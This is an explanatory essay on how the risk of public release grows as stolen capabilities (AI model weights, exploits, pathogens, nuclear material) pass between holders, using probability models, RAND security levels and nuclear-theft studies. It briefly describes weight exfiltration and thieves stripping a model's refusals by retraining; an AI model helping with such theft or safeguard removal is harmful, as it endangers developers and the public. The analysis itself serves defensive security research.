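# How the risk of public release grows as a stolen capability passes from holder to holder

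## What it means for a stolen capability to have many holders

A thief who copies a hacking tool, a weapon design or a trained AI model can give further copies to other people, who can do the same. The number of holders may keep growing for years after the theft, and any holder may let its copy become public. The chance of public release depends on how many holders there are, how well each guards its copy and how long each keeps it.

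In a hypothetical case, a state's intelligence service breaks into an AI developer and copies the weights of its best model, the learned numbers that make the model work. The service gives one copy to a military agency of the same government and another to a private contractor, which adapts the model for hacking operations. An employee of the contractor passes the files to a criminal group that occasionally works for the state. Some months later, a member of the group posts them on a public file-sharing site. By then, a single theft had given four outside organisations the model, including a criminal group that the intelligence service never chose to share it with.

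Each of those four is a *holder*: a state, agency, company or group that has a usable copy and controls access to it. A *transfer* happens when a copy reaches a new holder without becoming public, whether the old holder sold it, gave it away or lost it to a thief. A *public release*, or leak, happens when a copy becomes available to anyone who wants it, whether by accident, theft or choice. Selling the files to a few vetted buyers on a closed forum is therefore a series of transfers, while posting an open download link is a public release. A holder's *leak rate* is the chance per year that its copy becomes public. In the invented case, the contractor made a transfer, and the leak came from the criminal group.

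A person can use a model without having a copy of it. If the contractor had only sent questions over a network to a model running on the agency's machines, the agency would have remained the sole holder of that copy. The distinction is somewhat less clear because a user can train a second model to imitate the first one's answers. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this under "distillation", and *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), counts it among the ways of stealing a model.

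A holder is also rarely one person. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directed the RAND centre behind that report, gives a hypothetical example. If a company gives fifty employees full read access to the weights and is 98 per cent sure that each is loyal, there is still almost a two-thirds chance that at least one will betray it. Any estimate of a holder's leak rate should therefore include the number of people inside it who have access.

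### Copies accumulate

When copies of stolen model weights pass from one organisation to another, each new holder adds its own risk of a leak to that of the earlier holders. Suppose a new organisation receives a copy at the start of each year. In the fourth year, four organisations have the weights, and each of the first three is as able to leak them as before. If a stolen painting passed through four owners in the same period, only the present owner could lose it, because a painting is in one place at a time.

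*A Taxonomy of Access Control* (Schneier, 2022) describes a scheme that Ittay Eyal developed for cryptocurrency wallets, in which a secret key is in one of four states. It is safe if only the user has access, lost if nobody does, stolen if only the adversary does, and leaked if both do. Almost every "theft" of weights is a leak in Eyal's sense, because the developer still has access to them. His sense of "leak" is wider than the one used here, since a single adversary with access is enough. Tim Stevens, commenting on Schneier's post, thought that the case in which everyone has access should be a separate state, "disclosed", with its own probability of a key entering it from the other states. The probability that matters here is that of a capability passing from a few holders to everyone.

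An owner that still has its files may not learn that anyone else has them. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the intruders who entered government departments and companies through SolarWinds software updates, in a campaign that began in 2019, had about fourteen months of undetected access. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The files for a frontier model run to terabytes, though, and an unexplained transfer of that size is easier to spot than the loss of a password. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) builds on this with a scheme meant to lengthen covert copying from minutes or hours to days or years.

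Such monitoring protects only the developer's copy. A few terabytes fit on a single hard disk, and the contractor in the invented case may have no system to detect an employee copying them. The contractor could be as unaware of the next transfer as the developer was of the first theft. Quite possibly, nobody in the chain knows how many holders there are.

### What weights are, and why nobody can take them back

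A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs are good. Training costs far more than running the finished model. RAND cites 2024 figures of a reported 78 million dollars to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Someone who has the weights avoids the training cost. To run the model, they need only suitable hardware and a description of its structure, some of which they may be able to work out from the weights.

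Possession also removes most of the restraints on an ordinary user. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The holder of a copy runs it where the developer can't see, and can remove the refusals with a modest amount of further training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, called safeguards on a model whose weights are public "effectively meaningless".

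Once a copy is public, nobody can undo the release. The developer may persuade one site to delete the files, but it cannot reach the people who have already downloaded them, any of whom can post them again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" from that moment, and therefore calls for research on tracing harmful models in circulation. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day has already leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports on a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in 2024.

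The damage from a public hacking tool is a little easier to limit than the damage from a public set of model weights. An exploit works through a flaw in someone's software, and once the maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch that stops the exploit on every machine that installs it. Many machines never get the patch. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware, another of RAND's examples, attacked out-of-date systems from 2015 to 2018 using flaws identified between 2010 and 2012. Still, the number of targets shrinks as machines are patched. With public weights, defenders can fix particular weaknesses that the model finds, but they have no patch that stops the model itself from working.

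A public release can be irreversible without being harmful, and many people think public weights do good. In July 2026 more than seventy companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. CBS News quotes their argument that such models "broaden defensive capability" and let people find and repair flaws. But the letter concerns models that a developer decided to publish. Before release, that developer can take the steps that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends, filtering dangerous material out of the training data and testing how much harm a hostile user could do by retraining the model. A developer that meant to keep its weights private, and relied on watching its users, may have skipped those steps, in which case a leak of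 its model would be worse than a planned release of a similar one.

### Security levels for developers

The usual yardstick for how well an organisation protects weights comes from RAND, which defined five security levels by the attacker that each should stop:

| Level | Attacker that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts |
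| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

SL3 requires two independent layers of security and SL4 requires four. SL5 requires eight, and the weights must stay on a network isolated from the outside world except when the model is in production use. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not be achieved with what existed at the time. Its experts largely agreed about the lowest two levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. A few thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore better treated as goals than as tested barriers.

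RAND has since extended the scheme in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", and adds a parallel scale for the research know-how behind a model. Know-how is spread across documents, conversations and people's memories, and a researcher can let it slip at a conference, so a count of its holders would mean very little. Weights, however, are discrete files, so they have a definite set of holders even when nobody knows who all of them are.

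Work on the top level, SL5, has gone further. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) offers a first draft of the requirements that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and hardware, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It describes an attacker equivalent to a thousand experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. It would physically limit how much data can leave the rooms that house the weights, which should prevent the loss of a whole model even if other defences fail. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort toward the same goal.

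RAND's security levels describe a developer's defences, and developers have begun to use them in their public commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that chose protection in line with SL2 for models able to give a first degree of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer's stated reason was that the people who would gain most from such help have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal the weights at the level of the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. This reasoning is sensible for direct theft, but it fails for anyone further down the chain of holders. The criminal group in the invented case needed an acquaintance at the contractor and never had to break into the developer.

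Thieves and those they supply don't have to meet any of these security levels, but the levels can still describe how well they protect their copies. Few attackers could steal a copy from an agency at SL4, while many could steal one from a hacktivist group at SL1. A holder's skill at stealing is a poor guide to its level, since RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security includes several American intelligence agencies. The levels measure resistance to theft, including theft by insiders, so they don't capture the risk that a holder with excellent security will decide to publish.

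### How many, how leaky, how long

The risk of public release depends on the number of holders and on each holder's leak rate. Every transfer raises the number of holders, which falls only when a holder destroys its last copy, and outsiders can rarely check whether that has happened. A holder's leak rate reflects its security, the number of people with access, and any reasons it has to publish. The chance that the capability stays private is the product of each holder's chance of keeping its copy private, so many careful holders can be more dangerous than one careless holder.

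The remaining quantity, and the hardest to estimate, is how long each holder has a copy while it still matters. RAND observes that once a model is public, there is no value in securing particular copies of it. Much the same is true once a different public model can do everything the stolen one can. This may happen sooner for some uses than for others. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, concedes that its open-weight model Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But according to CBS News, Moonshot also reports that Kimi K3 beats the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If the claim is correct, a leak of either closed model would add little for someone who wants only that skill.

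Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose their value as newer models overtake them. Nevo said it depends on the threat. If countries are competing for the best model, a stolen copy does lose its value, although it may first give the thief years of advantage. If the fear is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, the stolen copy is just as dangerous after the developer builds a better one a few months later. That danger doesn't shrink until defenders can block the particular misuse or an equally dangerous model is public anyway.

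## How leak probabilities combine across holders and years

A *series system* is one that fails as soon as any of its parts fails. Engineers named it after lamps wired in a single loop, where one dead bulb puts out all the others. For secrecy, the parts are the holders. Multiplying their chances of keeping their copies private gives the chance that nobody leaks, but only if they leak independently of each other. The chance of a public release is then 1 minus that product.

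This product rule is called Lusser's law. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, connect it with the V-1, a German missile of the Second World War. They repeat post-war reports that the first ten V-1s all blew up on the launching pad or came down too soon in the English Channel, although the builders had tried to use high-quality parts. The builders called in the mathematician Robert Lusser, who worked out that if a missile needs all its parts, its reliability is the product of theirs. A missile with a thousand parts that each work 99.9 per cent of the time works about 37 per cent of the time. According to The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law*, by the mid-1950s Lusser was head of reliability at Redstone Arsenal, the American rocket centre in Alabama, and suspected that the propulsion systems in his charge could never be reliable enough.

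### Four holders in one year

Take the invented case of the stolen model again. Suppose that in a given year the intelligence service has a 2 per cent chance of leaking, the military agency 10 per cent, the contractor 15 per cent and the criminal group 20 per cent. These figures are illustrations and rest on no evidence. With p for each holder's yearly chance, the chance P of at least one leak is

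If four holders have independent leak probabilities of p₁ = 0.02, p₂ = 0.10, p₃ = 0.15 and p₄ = 0.20, the probability that at least one of them leaks the capability is P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄) = 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.40.

The four together have a 40 per cent chance of a leak within the year, twice that of the criminal group alone. If one of them destroys its copy at the start of the year, the total falls by very different amounts:

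| Holder that destroys its copy | Its own yearly chance of a leak | Chance of a leak among the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service | 2% | 39% |
| Military agency | 10% | 33% |
| Contractor | 15% | 29% |
| Criminal group | 20% | 25% |

In a series system like this one, the total risk of a leak is higher than the risk from the weakest link, the criminal group, because the other holders can leak in years when the group doesn't. Counting only the weakest link would put the total too low, at 20 per cent, or at 15 per cent once the group had destroyed its copy.

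The saying is still a decent guide to where to start. Removing the criminal group's copy lowers the total by 15 points, compared with little more than 1 for the intelligence service's copy. But the saying doesn't show how much risk remains afterwards, and it is badly misleading when there are many careful holders. Twelve holders as careful as the intelligence service have a combined 22 per cent chance of a leak, slightly more than the criminal group alone.

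### From one year to several

A holder with a yearly chance p that keeps its copy for t years has a chance of (1 − p) multiplied by itself t times of never leaking. This becomes awkward when holders get their copies at different dates, so it helps to convert each yearly chance into a *hazard*, h = −ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. The hazard treats the risk as spread evenly through the year. For a careful holder it is almost the same number as p (a 2 per cent chance gives a hazard of 0.0202), and for a careless one it is a little larger (20 per cent gives 0.223). The advantage is that hazards add up. The cumulative leak probability, the chance that at least one copy has become public by a given date, is

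P = 1 − exp(−(h₁t₁ + h₂t₂ + … + hₙtₙ)),

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. The four hazards in the illustration sum to 0.511, which gives 40 per cent for one year, as before. If all four holders keep their copies for four years, the figure is 87 per cent.

Holders seldom get their copies at once, though. Suppose the four receive theirs a year apart, from the most careful holder to the least careful, the criminal group. By the end of the fourth year they have accumulated ten holder-years (a holder-year is one holder keeping a copy for one year), and the chance of a leak has reached 61 per cent. If the order is reversed, the total is still ten holder-years, but the chance is 80 per cent because the criminal group has had its copy for four years instead of one.

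When a holder destroys its copy, its term in the sum stops growing. The risk it has already added remains, because the copy may have leaked before it was destroyed.

### What each further holder adds

CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy*, a guide for people who must warn software makers about a flaw before the public learns of it, wrongly states that the cumulative probability of a leak "increases exponentially" with the number of parties. In the guide's own example, where each party has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is about 1 per cent with 10 parties, 10 per cent with 100 and 63 per cent with 1,000, which is not exponential growth.

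The quantity that changes exponentially is the chance of secrecy, which falls to 37 per cent of its previous value with every further thousand parties. The chance of a leak rises by 63 points with the first thousand, by 23 with the second and by about 9 with the third, and creeps towards 1 after that. Anyone who took the word "exponentially" at face value would expect the first few transfers of a stolen tool to be nearly harmless and the later ones to be the dangerous ones. Among equally careful holders the opposite is true, since each new one adds slightly less than the one before. (The number of holders may itself grow exponentially for a while, if each passes copies on, but that is a separate process.)

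The guide's practical advice still holds after the correction: it recommends shortening the embargo, the period during which everyone has agreed to keep quiet, as a more reliable remedy than trimming the list of recipients. When a flaw turned up in Log4j, software built into thousands of products, CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors. If each vendor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, the chance of a leak would have been 81 per cent by the product rule. In the formula, halving the holding times has the same effect as halving the number of equally careful holders. However, an embargo has a planned end because the vendors publish a fix, whereas the holders of a stolen model have no date after which secrecy stops mattering.

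A larger group may also contain worse secret-keepers. CERT/CC warns that a wider audience is more likely to include parties unused to embargoes. In an example from The Noisy Channel, a blog, each employee has a chance of just under 1 in 4,000 of leaking a given secret. A company of 20,000 would then have a 99 per cent chance of leaking it, a company of 900 a chance below 20 per cent, and a start-up of 90 a chance of about 2 per cent. The author suspects that the real contrast is greater, because people in large organisations have less of a stake in their employer's success. If late recipients of stolen copies are likewise more careless than early ones, later transfers may add more risk than the first.

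### Grimes's estimate from exposed secrets

The value of p in the formula is hard to estimate. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate it for people who share a secret, to test whether large conspiracies could last. He worked backwards from three scandals that insiders had exposed, assuming that the chance of a leak had reached at least one half by the date of exposure.

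| Exposed secret | People involved, at most | Years until exposure | Chance of a leak per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

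Grimes applied the lowest of the three values to some popular conspiracy theories. If NASA had faked the Moon landings and all 411,000 of its people had known the secret, the chance of exposure would have passed 95 per cent in 3.7 years. He also calculated how many people could share a secret while keeping the chance of exposure below 5 per cent: 2,531 for five years, 1,257 for ten and 125 for a hundred. Each pair multiplies to roughly 12,500 person-years, because in this range the formula depends almost entirely on the number of people times the number of years.

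The paper contained an error that anyone counting holders could repeat. Grimes also considered groups that shrink as members die or disappear, and his graphs showed their cumulative chance of exposure rising to a peak and then falling. For 5,000 people whose number halves every ten years, the chance reached 12 per cent after 14 years before falling. A cumulative chance can't fall, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader comment on the journal's website, compares the graphs to a medical trial in which dead patients come back to life. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) explains that the formula treated the group as though it had always been as small as it was at the end.

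Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula with an integral, which adds up the risk as the group changes. The corrected chance of a leak from the shrinking group, calculated from his figures, is about 20 per cent after 14 years and levels off near 30 per cent. His main results assumed groups of constant size, so the correction did not change them. For stolen copies, the equivalent mistake would be to count only present holders and leave out past ones.

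The correction left another problem in place. Grimes first computes the chance that at least one of N people leaks within a year,

φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

and then uses φ as the hazard, so that the chance of exposure after t years is 1 − exp(−tφ). A probability can't exceed 1, but a hazard can. However many people share the secret, this formula therefore needs about three years to reach 95 per cent. The effect shows up when Grimes changes the unit of time. In the 2016 paper, 714,000 drug-company employees hiding a cure for cancer take 3.17 years to reach 95 per cent. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, works in weeks, with practically the same chance per person, and 886,640 employees take only 45 weeks. The larger workforce accounts for little of the difference. With hazards that add up properly, the 2016 group would have needed about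 one year (again, arithmetic on his inputs).

His critics have mostly disputed the values of p. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes sampled only secrets that came out, and nobody can count those that didn't. This makes p too high. Hagen also objects that Grimes used whole-agency headcounts, which makes p too low. The figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the entire staff of the NSA, most of whom presumably knew nothing of the programme. Grimes acknowledged both problems and thought the second outweighed the first. He may be right, but he had no data to show it.

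The spread between his cases is much larger than the effect of either bias. By the product rule, the chance of a leak among a thousand people over ten years is 4 per cent with the lowest value and 91 per cent with the highest. A range that wide is no basis for deciding whether a particular secret is safe, although three estimates are better than none, as the journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied to critics on its website.

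Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's observation that none of the three scandals was exposed by a conspirator. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, was a worried employee of the public health service that ran it. Hagen replies that such people were still insiders, and concludes that what matters is how many people are in a position to find out. For model weights, that includes technicians who can reach the files but have no part in the project.

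Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is always fatal. Lloyd Jowers confessed to a small role in the killing of Martin Luther King and implicated government agencies, and a jury in a civil case agreed with him, but the press paid little attention. The assumption is sounder for a stolen tool than for the conspiracies Grimes had in mind, because people can disregard a confession but a leaked exploit works for whoever downloads it. Grimes's values of p fit stolen tools less well, because anyone who knows a secret can talk about it, but releasing a file requires access to it.

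### Klotz and Sylvester's estimate for laboratories

Laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens are a closer parallel. Each is an organisation with something that could escape, and regulators keep a count of both laboratories and accidents. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen*, used American data for 2004 to 2010. In those seven years an average of 292 registered laboratories had four infections among their workers that went undetected or unreported, so that an infected person could have walked out of the door. Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years make 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. If ten laboratories worked on such pathogens for ten years, the chance of at least one escape would be

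1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ = 0.18,

or 18 per cent, nearly a hundred times the figure for a single laboratory in a single year.

Klotz and Sylvester think that 0.2 per cent is too low. All four infections happened in laboratories at the second-highest level of containment, but the total of 2,044 also includes laboratories at other levels because the authorities had not supplied a breakdown. The estimate is also uncertain because it rests on only four infections. The usual 95 per cent range for a count of four is about one to ten, which would put the result for ten laboratories between 5 and 39 per cent (a calculation from their data).

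Other sources disagree by much more than that. The US Department of Homeland Security first put the risk of an escape from a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas at about 70 per cent over fifty years, or 2.4 per cent a year. At that rate, ten laboratories would have a 91 per cent chance of an escape in ten years. The department later cut its estimate to 0.11 per cent over the fifty years, which would give the ten laboratories a 0.2 per cent chance over ten years. A committee of the National Research Council, the body overseeing the assessment, rejected the lower figure, partly because it assumed over-optimistic rates of human error.

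Klotz's other calculations use the same product rule, and their results also depend heavily on the yearly chance of an escape from one laboratory. In *Managing Risks That Endanger Health*, he finds that 42 laboratories reach an 80 per cent chance of an escape in 12.8 years, which implies a yearly chance of about 0.3 per cent for each. For 30 laboratories, Klotz (2015) gives 45 per cent using the American data, 6 per cent using a yearly chance ten times smaller, and 0.03 per cent using the one-in-a-million figure he takes from the virologist Ron Fouchier.

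Klotz and Sylvester put the chance that one infected worker sets off a pandemic at between 1 and 30 per cent. They multiply 30 per cent by the 91 per cent chance of an escape to get their worst case, a 27 per cent chance of a pandemic. The product rule covers only the public release of a leaked capability, so estimating the harm also requires the chance that release leads to damage.

### Holders that do not leak independently

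The committee criticized the department's lower figure partly for its "inappropriate treatment of dependencies". The product rule assumes independence, but holders of the same stolen files may, for example, store them with the same software, employ the same contractors or answer to the same government.

Even when nobody knows how the holders are connected, P is at least the largest single probability and at most the sum of them all. For the four holders of the stolen model, these limits are 20 and 47 per cent. P would be 20 per cent if the other three leaked only in years when the criminal group also leaked, and 47 per cent if no two holders ever leaked in the same year. A single attacker who chose among the holders and could manage only one break-in a year could produce something close to the second case. If the holders leak independently, P is 40 per cent, which is nearer the upper limit.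 When all the probabilities are small, the upper limit and the product rule give almost the same result. For ten holders at 0.1 per cent each, the sum is 1 per cent and the rule gives 0.996 per cent.

A *common cause* is one event or flaw that can make several holders fail together. Safety engineers worry about common causes because they defeat backups. For example, a single flood could stop both emergency pumps at a nuclear plant. For secrecy, common causes lower the total probability of a leak, for the same risk per holder. A single leak does the damage and a simultaneous second one adds nothing, so when leaks cluster, more years pass without any.

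Suppose ten holders each have an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is then 40 per cent. If 2 of each holder's 5 percentage points instead come from a flaw in storage software that all ten use, and an intruder who finds the flaw publishes every copy, each holder's chance of a leak is still 5 per cent, but the chance of at least one leak drops to 28 per cent.

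The shared flaw lowers the total only if the 5 per cent already includes it. An analyst who estimates each holder's risk from its own history will probably leave out an event that has never happened, and adding it afterwards raises the total to 41 per cent. A war or the fall of a government is easy to leave out for this reason, although it could expose several agencies' copies at once.

### When nobody knows the leak rate

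Holders may also be alike in ways that an analyst can't observe. They may all guard stolen weights closely to keep an advantage over rivals, or they may all treat them like any other borrowed software. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an even chance that all ten holders have an annual leak rate of 1 per cent and an even chance that all have a rate of 9 per cent. The average rate is still 5 per cent. The chance of at least one leak in a year is just under 10 per cent in the good case and 61 per cent in the bad case. The average of the two is 35 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for ten holders known to have a rate of 5 per cent.

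The total is lower because the extra leaks in the bad case tend to fall in years that would have had one anyway, while the good case has many more years without a leak. The gap is wider after ten years, when holders with a known leak rate of 5 per cent have a 99 per cent chance of a leak. Holders whose rate is uncertain have an 82 per cent chance, since there is a fair chance that they were careful all along. This happens only if the uncertainty is shared across holders. If a separate coin toss decided each holder's leak rate, the chance of a leak in the first year would return to 40 per cent.

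A quiet year is also informative. A year without a leak is much more likely if all ten holders are at 1 per cent (90 per cent) than if all are at 9 per cent (39 per cent). When such a year has passed, the probability of the low rate rises from one half to

0.904 ÷ (0.904 + 0.389) = 0.70,

and the chance of a leak in the following year falls from 35 to 25 per cent. The holders are no more careful than they were. The analyst has simply learned something about them, and would learn nothing of the kind about holders already known to be at 5 per cent. The inference also requires that someone would notice a leak, and that the holders are still the same ones. A quiet record says little about a criminal group that got its copy last month.

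Shared uncertainty about the leak rate lowers the total risk compared with a calculation that uses the average rate. But people who are unsure by a factor of a hundred tend to pick a middle value instead, which can greatly understate the risk. If the yearly rate is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, the middle value is 1 per cent, ten times the lower rate and a tenth of the higher. Ten holders at 1 per cent have just under a 10 per cent chance of a leak in a year. Averaging over the two possibilities gives 33 per cent, nearly all of it from the case in which the rate is 10 per cent. Published values for pathogen laboratories differ by more than a factor of a hundred, so a single middle value could be badly misleading there too.

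### Layers of defence and extra copies

In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, Hoepman objects to treating security as a chain. He argues that a well-designed system has spare protection, like an aircraft that can land after losing an engine. A burglar who breaks the weakest lock in a house still has to get past the alarm, and an intruder who gets through a company's firewall still has to get past network monitoring and then anti-virus software. Hoepman instead compares security to a wall that people shoot at, where one hole is seldom big enough to crawl through.

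Within a single holder, each independent layer of defence reduces the chance of a leak. Suppose that the contractor in the invented case faces one serious break-in attempt a year, that its outer defences fail half the time, and that its monitoring misses 30 per cent of the intruders who get in. The attempt succeeds only if both fail, so the contractor's yearly chance of a leak is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 per cent. A further barrier that stops half of the remaining intruders would cut that to 7.5 per cent, and the total for all four holders from 40 to 35 per cent. RAND's demand for several independent layers at its upper security levels relies on the same multiplication, which works only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's password opens all of them, they can fail together, and the contractor's risk is higher than the calculated figure.

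Adding holders has the opposite effect, because an intruder has to get through every layer at a holder but needs to succeed at only one holder. Giving a fifth copy to an agency as careful as the intelligence service would raise the yearly total from 40 to 41 per cent, and no level of security at the new agency could bring it below 40. An extra holder could lower the total only indirectly, by making one of the others safer or leading it to delete its copy.

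The objection is stronger if the thief divides the files instead of copying them. Secret sharing, a cryptographic technique, splits a file into pieces that are useless unless enough of them are combined. If the thief gave each of the four organisations one piece, all four pieces were necessary, and the pieces leaked with the same probabilities as the copies, the chance of all four becoming public within a year would be 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.006 per cent. Each further piece required would make a leak of the whole model less likely. But an organisation with one piece can't run the model, which defeats the purpose of sharing it, and any organisation that combines the pieces to use it then has a complete copy that could leak.

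## What nuclear theft models say about many sites and weak sites

The product rule gives each holder its own chance of failing, independent of the others, which suits accidents and careless employees. But an outside thief who can manage only one break-in a year has to choose a target, so a hundred more targets don't lead to a hundred more break-ins. Nuclear security specialists have worked on this problem for decades. The material for a bomb, highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium separated from spent reactor fuel, is kept at a few hundred sites with very unequal security, and terrorists would need to rob only one.

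### Sites, quantities or attempts

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, assumes that a few groups make a few theft attempts and prefer the places where they expect to succeed. He contrasts this approach with two earlier ones. Roger Avedon's 1997 dissertation on civilian plutonium gave each facility a fixed probability of theft, so the total risk rises in proportion to the number of facilities. Edwin Zebrowski's 1984 analysis for a committee of the US Congress made the risk from each category of material proportional to the quantity in it.

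The models give different results when a country splits one store of plutonium between two sites. The risk doubles under Avedon's assumption but stays the same under Zebrowski's, because the total amount of plutonium hasn't changed. In Bunn's model, the change in risk depends on whether the new site is easier to rob than the old one. If the two are equally secure, the same thieves make the same number of attempts with the same chance of success, so the second site adds little risk.

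Bunn objects to judging a site's risk by how much material it holds. He argues that a site with enough for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than one with enough for ten, since a thief needs enough for only one. He makes an exception for plants that process large amounts every year, where an insider could take a little at a time without anyone noticing.

### Bunn's example, step by step

Bunn's illustration has two terrorist groups capable of a nuclear attack, each with a 30 per cent chance of a serious attempt to get a weapon or material in any year. That makes an average of 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt takes one of four routes:

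| Route | Chance that the group chooses it | Chance that it succeeds | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The last column adds up to 20 per cent, the chance that an attempt ends with the group holding what it wanted. The group must then turn the material into a working bomb (40 per cent) and deliver and detonate it (70 per cent). The chance that a single attempt leads to a nuclear explosion is therefore

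0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056,

or 5.6 per cent. With 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − 0.056)⁰·⁶ = 0.034,

and over ten years it is

1 − (1 − 0.034)¹⁰ = 0.29.

The article's printed equations contain two misprints. One gives the chance of success with a state as 0.5 instead of 0.05, which would raise the chance per attempt to 8.1 per cent. The other raises 0.056 instead of 0.944 to the power 0.6, which would give a yearly risk of 82 per cent. Bunn's stated results are correct. The fractional power is a shortcut, because the number of attempts must be a whole number, but treating the two groups separately also gives 29 per cent over ten years.

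This calculation doesn't include the number of sites. With twice as many, the two groups would still make about six attempts in ten years. More sites can raise the risk only by making each attempt more likely to succeed or by leading the groups to try more often.

### Why extra sites still matter

Each additional site may be the one with security weak enough for thieves to defeat. Bunn describes the world's nuclear security as "lumpy" because sites within a country cluster around the level its rules require, but no binding global rules hold countries to the same level. When he wrote, some research reactors fuelled with highly enriched uranium had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence. A country also has less reason to spend money on guards if it thinks most of the danger comes from thefts in other countries.

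A small invented example shows how the weak tail of the distribution works. Let each site have a 5 per cent chance of being weak. An attempt succeeds half the time at a weak site and 5 per cent of the time at any other. The chance of at least one successful theft in a year then depends on how many attempts there are and on how well the thieves choose:

| Number of sites | One attempt, at a random site | One attempt, at the weakest site | One attempt at every site |
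|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 10 | 7% | 23% | 53% |
| 20 | 7% | 34% | 78% |
| 50 | 7% | 47% | 98% |

If thieves choose blindly, extra sites don't change the risk. If they can identify the weakest site, the risk rises with the number of sites but never passes 50 per cent, because they still make only one attempt, which fails half the time. In the last column, which is close to Avedon's assumption, the risk approaches certainty.

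If a government closed ten of its twenty sites at random, the risk from a well-informed thief would fall from 34 to 23 per cent. But on average only one of the twenty sites is weak, and finding and repairing every weak site would cut the risk to 5 per cent without closing any.

Real thieves probably fall somewhere between choosing sites blindly and knowing which are weakest. Bunn points out that outsiders can't easily see how a site guards against its own staff until they have someone inside. He was also puzzled to find no confirmed terrorist attack on a nuclear site or shipment that was clearly meant to steal weapons or material, even though some sites would have been easy to overpower. Terrorists may not have known which sites held suitable material, or may have expected an open assault to set off a huge search. Some reactors had poor security for years without suffering the raids that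 a strict weakest-site model would predict.

Evidence from ordinary crime supports the assumption better. Bunn (2015), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, describes how a gang largely from Serbia robbed a cash depot at Västberga, Sweden, in 2009. The robbers arrived by helicopter with automatic weapons and explosives, put objects that looked like bombs at the police heliport and scattered spikes on nearby roads. Sweden's reputation as a safe country did not deter them. Bunn expects nuclear thieves to travel in the same way, and writes the risk at one site as the product of the chance of an attempt, the chance that it succeeds and the chance that the thieves can make a bomb from what they take. The chance of an attempt depends on the other two, so thieves are more likely to target a site that is easy to rob and holds suitable material, and an attempt there is also more likely to lead to a bomb.

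Bunn's earlier dissertation, *Guardians at the Gates of Hell* (2007), ranks sites and shipments by their security, the threats around them, and the quantity and quality of their material. It singles out Russia, Pakistan and research reactors that run on highly enriched uranium (HEU). A fence that would be adequate in Canada may be useless in Pakistan, where armed groups are stronger.

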